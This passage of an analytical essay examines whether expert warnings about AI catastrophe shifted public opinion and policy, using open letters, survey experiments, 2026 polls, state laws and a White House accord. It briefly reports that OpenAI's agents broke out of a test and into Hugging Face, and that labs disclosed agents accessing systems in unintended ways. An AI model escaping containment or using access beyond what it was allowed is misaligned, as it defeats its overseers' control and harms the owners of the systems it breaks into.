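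OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared that people would use the model to write spam and fake news. GPT-2 is weak compared with today's models, so the delay has become a common example of a false alarm. But OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision, and it did little harm. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but roughly right about later, better models, which people did use to write spam and fake news.

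Since then, experts have signed four prominent open statements about more powerful AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and it released a chatbot before the end of the year. Emad Mostaque, who ran the developer Stability AI, signed the letter and then released a new language model in April. He kept to the letter's terms, because the model was far weaker than GPT-4, but neither man's actions suggest that he was alarmed.

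*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it and went on building more powerful models. They broke no promise, because the statement does not mention stopping, but people can reasonably wonder how firmly they hold a belief that changes so little of what they do. Company leaders usually answer that if they stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. SMARTmania reports that Irving told Reuters the companies exaggerate this problem and could stop unilaterally.

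In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, so most signatories had no such work of their own to stop and could only keep campaigning. The institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, spoke at an event Sanders held in April 2026, where another researcher, David Krueger, complained that three years of warnings had produced little response from governments.

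In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI at some point and that it hoped to help develop the means, according to a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. About five weeks later, OpenAI released its next model, Astra, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. The letter had asked for the ability to slow development without committing its signatories to use it. On 12 September, however, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed.

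Nobody complied with the pause letter or the call for a ban, but that does not make them false alarms. None of the four statements gave a date for a catastrophe, and a few years without one are weak evidence against a moderate risk. If AI carried a steady 10% chance of catastrophe per decade, the chance of getting through three years without one would be 97%. Someone who had given the warning a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 49% after those three years. The change should be smaller still if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, as most of these experts expect.

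This also makes the warnings hard to refute. One way to assess them is to look at the smaller things that experts said would come first. Three years after Altman asked for tests of whether a model could escape its developers' control, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, though OpenAI found out. That is some evidence for the warnings, and it is stronger than the evidence against them from the absence of a catastrophe.

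### Insiders could not speak freely

The silence of people who build AI is weak evidence that it is safe, because many of those at OpenAI were not free to speak. The company required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which were pay they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox in May 2024. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Piper then published company documents with his signature that contained the provision. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and said it would not take anyone's shares. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged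 staff from going to the authorities.

Before May 2024, silence from OpenAI's former employees was no evidence that they were unworried, though it is somewhat better evidence now. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Six of them withheld their names, including all those still at OpenAI. On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). People have many reasons to stay anonymous, but it is striking that nearly a quarter of the signatories did so when the letter's request was mild and OpenAI had publicly supported it.

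Some current employees of AI companies now speak openly on camera. SMARTmania reports that the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, so the interviews don't show how many insiders share their views.

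Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is still patchy. US whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report that someone has broken a law, and a company can build a dangerous AI system without breaking any. In May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to cover people who report dangers as well as violations. A California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion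 in damage. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist.

Employees also remain bound by ordinary confidentiality, so an insider can often publish a conclusion but not the internal results behind it. International Business Times quotes Coxon as saying that executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private, a claim outsiders cannot check.

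## Do warnings change what the public thinks?

Experts who are free to speak can also take their case to the public. Their warnings make people somewhat more worried about a catastrophe, at least when researchers ask soon afterwards. In September 2026, warnings about AI attracted enormous attention and reached far more people than any experiment could, but the most reliable polls from before and after show little change in opinion.

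### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence on messages comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

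The extinction headlines modestly raised participants' ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, as it would if about a quarter of readers moved up one step and nobody else moved. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31. That increase is only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could be due to chance once the analysis allows for the number of comparisons. The effect is probably real, but its size depends on the scale researchers use.

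Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common complaint, also made in Nature's 2023 editorial, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms as well, by 0.18 points. The only hint of distraction came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result was borderline after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so this one result is weak evidence of distraction.

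Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to take literally because the catastrophe would threaten humanity. Perhaps people give low impact ratings to harms they don't really believe will happen, even when asked to assume they will. If so, the ratings reflect how much people believe in a harm as much as how severe they think it would be.

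These experiments randomised what people read, so they can show cause and effect, which polls cannot. They do not show whether the effect lasts, because participants answered in the same survey that showed them the headlines. The published results are also limited to beliefs about AI. The team offered some participants a petition for responsible AI development, but the article does not report how many signed.

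### Which dangers people say would move them

Extinction may be the wrong subject for a warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A typical respondent therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

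Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth of six. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, but they fear a catastrophe themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

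The method can only rank the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would move people to act. There was no group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed anything. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the conclusion, since the most compelling message may not be the one that leads to political action.

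Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. Mental health scored badly largely because respondents disliked a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written warning about extinction might also have scored higher, although this is less likely because extinction did poorly in nearly every group.

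Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Avoidance of death can't fully explain the results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked above those about existential risk. The lack of experience fits better, since most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have nothing similar to help them picture the danger of a superintelligence.

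### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument might have more effect than a headline, which takes seconds to read. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

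The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median can exaggerate a change here because respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of those ranges. When the middle respondent moves from one of these ranges to the next, the median jumps by 20 points, even if few other people have moved. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

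Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, but the general pattern is plausible, because someone who has heard an argument many times has little left to learn from it.

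The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book on human extinction, and it was already very worried. Its median answer before the talk was 50%, whereas AI researchers' median answer in 2023 to the question that Kestin and Soares adapted was 5%. People like this may be unusually open to the argument, or they may have less room to become more worried. Either way, the result is weak evidence about Americans in general.

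The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. People who see the same question again after an hour of discussion can guess which answer the speaker hopes for. Some may also change their answer because they have thought about the question for longer. To separate these influences from the effect of the argument, the researchers would have needed to send a randomly chosen half of the volunteers to a talk on another subject and question everybody again weeks later. They would also have needed to keep track of people who dropped out, because another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise falls from about six points to about four.

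Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. But the paper states most of its limits, and its central claim is modest. The claim is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's much better designed study, which found that arguments about extinction can raise people's estimates of the risk somewhat, for a while.

### September 2026

The largest test of warnings so far came from real events rather than an experiment. Details of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came out over the summer. On 8 September, the Wall Street Journal published a warning by Jacob Coxon, made as he left Anthropic, that AI systems beyond human control could destroy civilisation. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the call.

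Posts by Coxon and a colleague got hundreds of millions of views, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Soares's publisher reported selling more copies of the book in one day than it usually sells in a week. Two parents stopped the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer at a school hockey game to ask what was going on. A late-night comedian, a film star and a Miami Bible study group took up the subject.

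This is strong evidence that people heard the warning but weaker evidence that they believed it, since people look things up when they are curious, and even a tenfold increase in visits to one article can involve a very small share of the population. Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit who sent friends a clip of Coxon, said a few agreed and others thought she was the weird friend. One business coach talked to a dozen or so chief executives that Thursday, and none of them took the threat seriously.

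The surge also complicates the previous year's message test, in which extinction came last among six themes. A warning about extinction now got more attention than any warning about jobs had. Soares had been making the same argument for years, but this time the person giving the warning had just quit a leading company, and AI agents had recently done something that looked like a small version of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages without varying who delivered them or what was in the news, both of which may matter more than the theme.

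### Polls that asked before and after

Before-and-after polls have no control group either, because the whole country was exposed to the news. A midterm election campaign and local fights over data centres were also going on, so a jump in concern would not prove that the warnings had caused it. Finding no change in concern would be more informative, because the warnings could then have had a large effect only if something else had cancelled it out.

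The Quinnipiac University Poll, which calls randomly generated telephone numbers, has asked Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September, the figure was 53%, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true change between March and September could be anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. The 11-point increase came in the year before the loudest warnings.

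The Quinnipiac question may not measure what changed, however, because someone can become frightened of superintelligence and still find AI useful day to day. YouGov has asked a question closer to the warnings, whether people are concerned about AI ending humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

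A 19-point rise is substantial, but two polls three years apart cannot show when it happened. Pew's yearly question suggests that much of it came before the warnings. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose 18 points, from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, before Coxon or Amodei gave their warnings. Over the same period, concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans in Pew's surveys but stayed level among conservatives in YouGov's. The warnings may have renewed concern among some conservatives, or the two questions may measure different things.

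The best evidence that the warnings changed opinion comes from YouGov's other polls that month. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for the Economist on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in the United Kingdom after the same week of warnings, and the American election cannot explain that rise.

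YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys, and such samples can give badly wrong results. For this reason, Roser (2026) excludes polls of this type from a comparison of polls on AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, when Pew got 3% from a random sample. But a biased sample can still measure change fairly well if the bias stays about the same. YouGov's evidence that concern rose is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how many people are concerned.

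In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative impact also rose slightly, from 36% to 39% in a month. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a change of up to about four points.

Polls show no sign that opinion on the pace of AI has changed. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September, 64% told AP-NORC it was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. The pollsters asked different questions, so the match could be a coincidence. Pew had 16% who were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers leave only about 3% unaccounted for. Among people who gave an opinion, about 75% said "too quickly" in February and 66% in September. This is probably not a real fall, because people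 who are pushed to choose may settle on "about right", but it makes a hidden rise less plausible. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May.

Worry also rose on subjects that the September warnings did not address. An Associated Press poll released in mid-September found about two-thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Warnings about extinction can't easily explain that increase. Democrats had been growing more negative about AI in general since well before September, which explains both trends. They may be reacting as much to the president as to AI. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which probably influenced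 both his supporters and his opponents.

### Polls taken once

Several pollsters asked new questions about extinction in September and October, and the results made headlines. Earlier polls had already found large numbers of worried people, so these results don't by themselves show a sudden change. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 YouGov poll that asked voters about that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran around the start of June 2026. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults began on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the detailed results. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the latest poll.

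| Date | Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
| Oct 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 Sept 2026 | Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
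| 24–27 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | At least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| 9–13 Oct 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The shares range from 27% to 70% before September 2026 and from 33% to 73% afterwards. Most of the variation within each period must come from the wording, since people can be "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely. The most comparable later polls are Politico's and ABC's. In the first, 37% said that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. A month later, 33% told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. Worry therefore does not seem to have kept growing, though the questions and samples differ.

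The polls do agree on which dangers worry people more. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Hacking may have come first because of the Hugging Face break-in, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Quinnipiac's September poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, found the same order. Participants in the headline experiments had also rated extinction below more familiar dangers, so even an unusual week of news about extinction seems not to have changed the ranking.

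Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what should be done about AI. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI altogether and most preferred to slow it down. These results are compatible, because a pause is temporary and Politico's reported choices did not include slowing down. Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless China slows down too. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. That is close to the eight in ten who chose careful development over speed in the Fox News poll of December 2025, so this too looks like an opinion people already held.

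### Did it last, and did anyone stop using AI?

Polls from a few weeks after the warnings cannot show whether any change lasted. In mid-November, Roser compared five high-quality surveys, four of which dated from before September. The fifth was the October poll, in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but there was no earlier round with the same question to compare it with. The next round of Pew's yearly question would be a much better test, because the last one, in June 2026, came shortly before the events.

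There is no good evidence that the warnings reduced the use of AI. The companies in the Wall Street Journal story reacted by becoming more careful. Ketryx, which sells software to makers of medical devices, said about half its customers had raised worries about AI that week, and its staff decided to review their risk-management systems. A cybersecurity firm said its customers were now preparing for break-ins they had assumed would not happen to them. One consultant said executives were wondering whether their employees' fears would affect adoption, which suggests they had not yet seen it happen.

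A fall in use would also be surprising given earlier polls. In an older YouGov survey on ways humanity might end, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may worry more because they have seen what AI can do, or because younger people both use it more and worry more. In October 2026, 50% of Americans still said AI was good for them personally, eight points more than said it was good for society.

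### Believing a warning without acting on it

Belief in extinction risk has surprisingly little connection with people's political priorities. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2% of voters who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, there may be no difference between the two groups.

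Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. They could name only two issues, so someone who named rent and health care could not also name AI. People may also say that extinction is likely without having thought about it much, or may think that nobody can prevent it. The pattern also appears in Europe. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the message test's authors, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

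All these figures on priorities predate September 2026. The importance people give AI is more likely to have changed then than their opinions about it, which many already held. But voters who now give AI more weight may not know whom to vote for. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

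## Have warnings and public worry changed AI policy?

Warnings and public worry have helped produce disclosure laws in two US states and helped stop Congress from overriding state laws, but they have not produced a federal law on the safety of frontier models. The strongest federal rule so far was an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
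| Oct 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Binding until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding, in stages |
| Sept 2024 | California's SB 1047 | None, because the governor vetoed it |
| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws | States stay free to legislate |
| Sept 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding |
| Dec 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies, not states |
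| Dec 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 |
| Mar 2026 | White House legislative framework | Advice to Congress |
| Sept 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None, because Congress has not passed it |
| Sept 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |

### The order of 2023

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers that existing laws give the president. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for military supply. Developers had to notify the government when training a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to the White House fact sheet in NCOIL's *Biden AI Exec Order*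 (2023). The order did not let officials block a release.

Expert warnings probably explain these duties best. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gives three examples of what makes a model dangerous: helping non-experts make biological or similar weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Amodei had warned senators about biological weapons three months earlier, and Bengio and Russell had warned them about losing control. Officials could have got these ideas from the same research rather than from the hearings. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, also told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had given the president more to worry about.

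Much of the 2023 US executive order on AI concerned familiar problems, such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies.

Trump revoked the order within days of taking office in January 2025 and later described it as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". The revocation resulted from the election, not from any new reason to doubt the warnings. A president can undo an order with a signature, so experts who persuade only a president may lose their gains after the next election.

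### Two state laws

California's first attempt at a binding law failed even though Hinton and Bengio supported it. SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. IBM had made a similar argument to U.S. senators the year before.

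Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It protects whistleblowers and requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold.

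No AI disaster happened between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, but the bills were different. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, among them the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 contains all three. Expert advice therefore explains this law better than public worry or any incident does. But the advice that prevailed was to make companies disclose more, which people can support whether they think the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

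New York's RAISE Act became weaker in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and bring the text closer to California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. Neither state's law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

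### The attempt to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version but turned against it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers. Public worry about familiar harms explains this vote much better than warnings about extinction do. Senators' opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, though, because they had little reason to vote for the moratorium once it was sure to lose.

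Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law, failed again that autumn, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It requires the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary to list the most "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list can lose some federal broadband money. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes a court or an act of Congress.

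The order's main justification is rivalry with other countries. It describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation, and it does not mention catastrophic risk. This is a weak objection to SB 53, since publishing a safety plan can hardly make a company with $500 million in revenue lose its lead over China. It is a more serious objection to a pause, which a Chinese developer could ignore.

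Public worry probably affected the order's exceptions. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. Voters in both parties want restrictions in the first two areas. The order does not list laws on frontier models among the exceptions. The exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing.

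In March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework for AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) summarises it as a call on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Most of these goals address existing public worries, but none concerns losing control of AI.

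### A ban and a pledge

In response to the alarm of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would make today's AI illegal. Expert warnings explain why the bill was introduced, since Sanders cites them frequently, but it has not become law.

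On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be policing each other, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

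The month's warnings probably explain the timing of the meeting, but part of what the companies promised stems from actual incidents. One clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits them to ensuring that a model "does not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly that kind.

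AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, points out that the accord's 308-word text names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. It argues that the signatories already did everything in the accord and had publicly asked for more. It also suggests that they may be writing future rules to suit themselves, because the accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

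Seven companies had made similar promises at the White House in July 2023, and Biden's binding order followed about three months later. Nothing comparable had followed the accord by early December 2026, and Trump still opposed new rules. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces existing consumer-protection law, may have more effect. AI Central reports that on 30 September the commission disclosed an investigation into how AI companies contain their agents and what the companies tell the public about incidents.

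### Europe's law and its delays

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, mainly out of concern about unsafe products, discrimination and surveillance, so the recent warnings do not explain its origin. Legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had shown that one program could be used for many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

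Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing loans, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. European businesses had also lobbied for a delay, and governments feared falling further behind the United States and China. If the rules take effect in December 2027, it will be six years and eight months after they were first proposed.

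### Worry without priority

Congress is slow too, but it can act faster when a harm is familiar and its victims are easy to identify. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, eleven months after its introduction. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the law. But there is still no federal safety law for frontier models, three and a half years after Altman first asked senators for a licensing agency.

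One reason is that voters care more about most other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. Voters could call any number of issues very important, and the average voter chose about eight (the 16 percentages add up to 823), so the 44% did not necessarily see AI as a top priority. AI was very important to 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% of supporters of Republican candidates.

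Many voters had AI in mind in the November midterms, but it was the main issue for few of them. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and voters did not have to rank them against anything else. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most said the economy or the state of democracy was the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

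In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that gives a reason to expect even this attention to fade. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. Their enthusiasm cools as they learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the problem. Attention then moves to a newer issue, though agencies and laws created during the alarm often survive.

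Downs thought public attention was most likely to fade when most people were not suffering from the problem themselves and when its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority. Both are true of catastrophic risk from AI. The problem also has to stop being exciting, which is less certain here because AI agents keep causing new incidents. Lawmaking can continue after attention starts to fade. Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973, after Downs had seen public interest in the environment begin to wane, though he expected that interest to decline more slowly than interest in most other problems.

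### Campaign money on both sides

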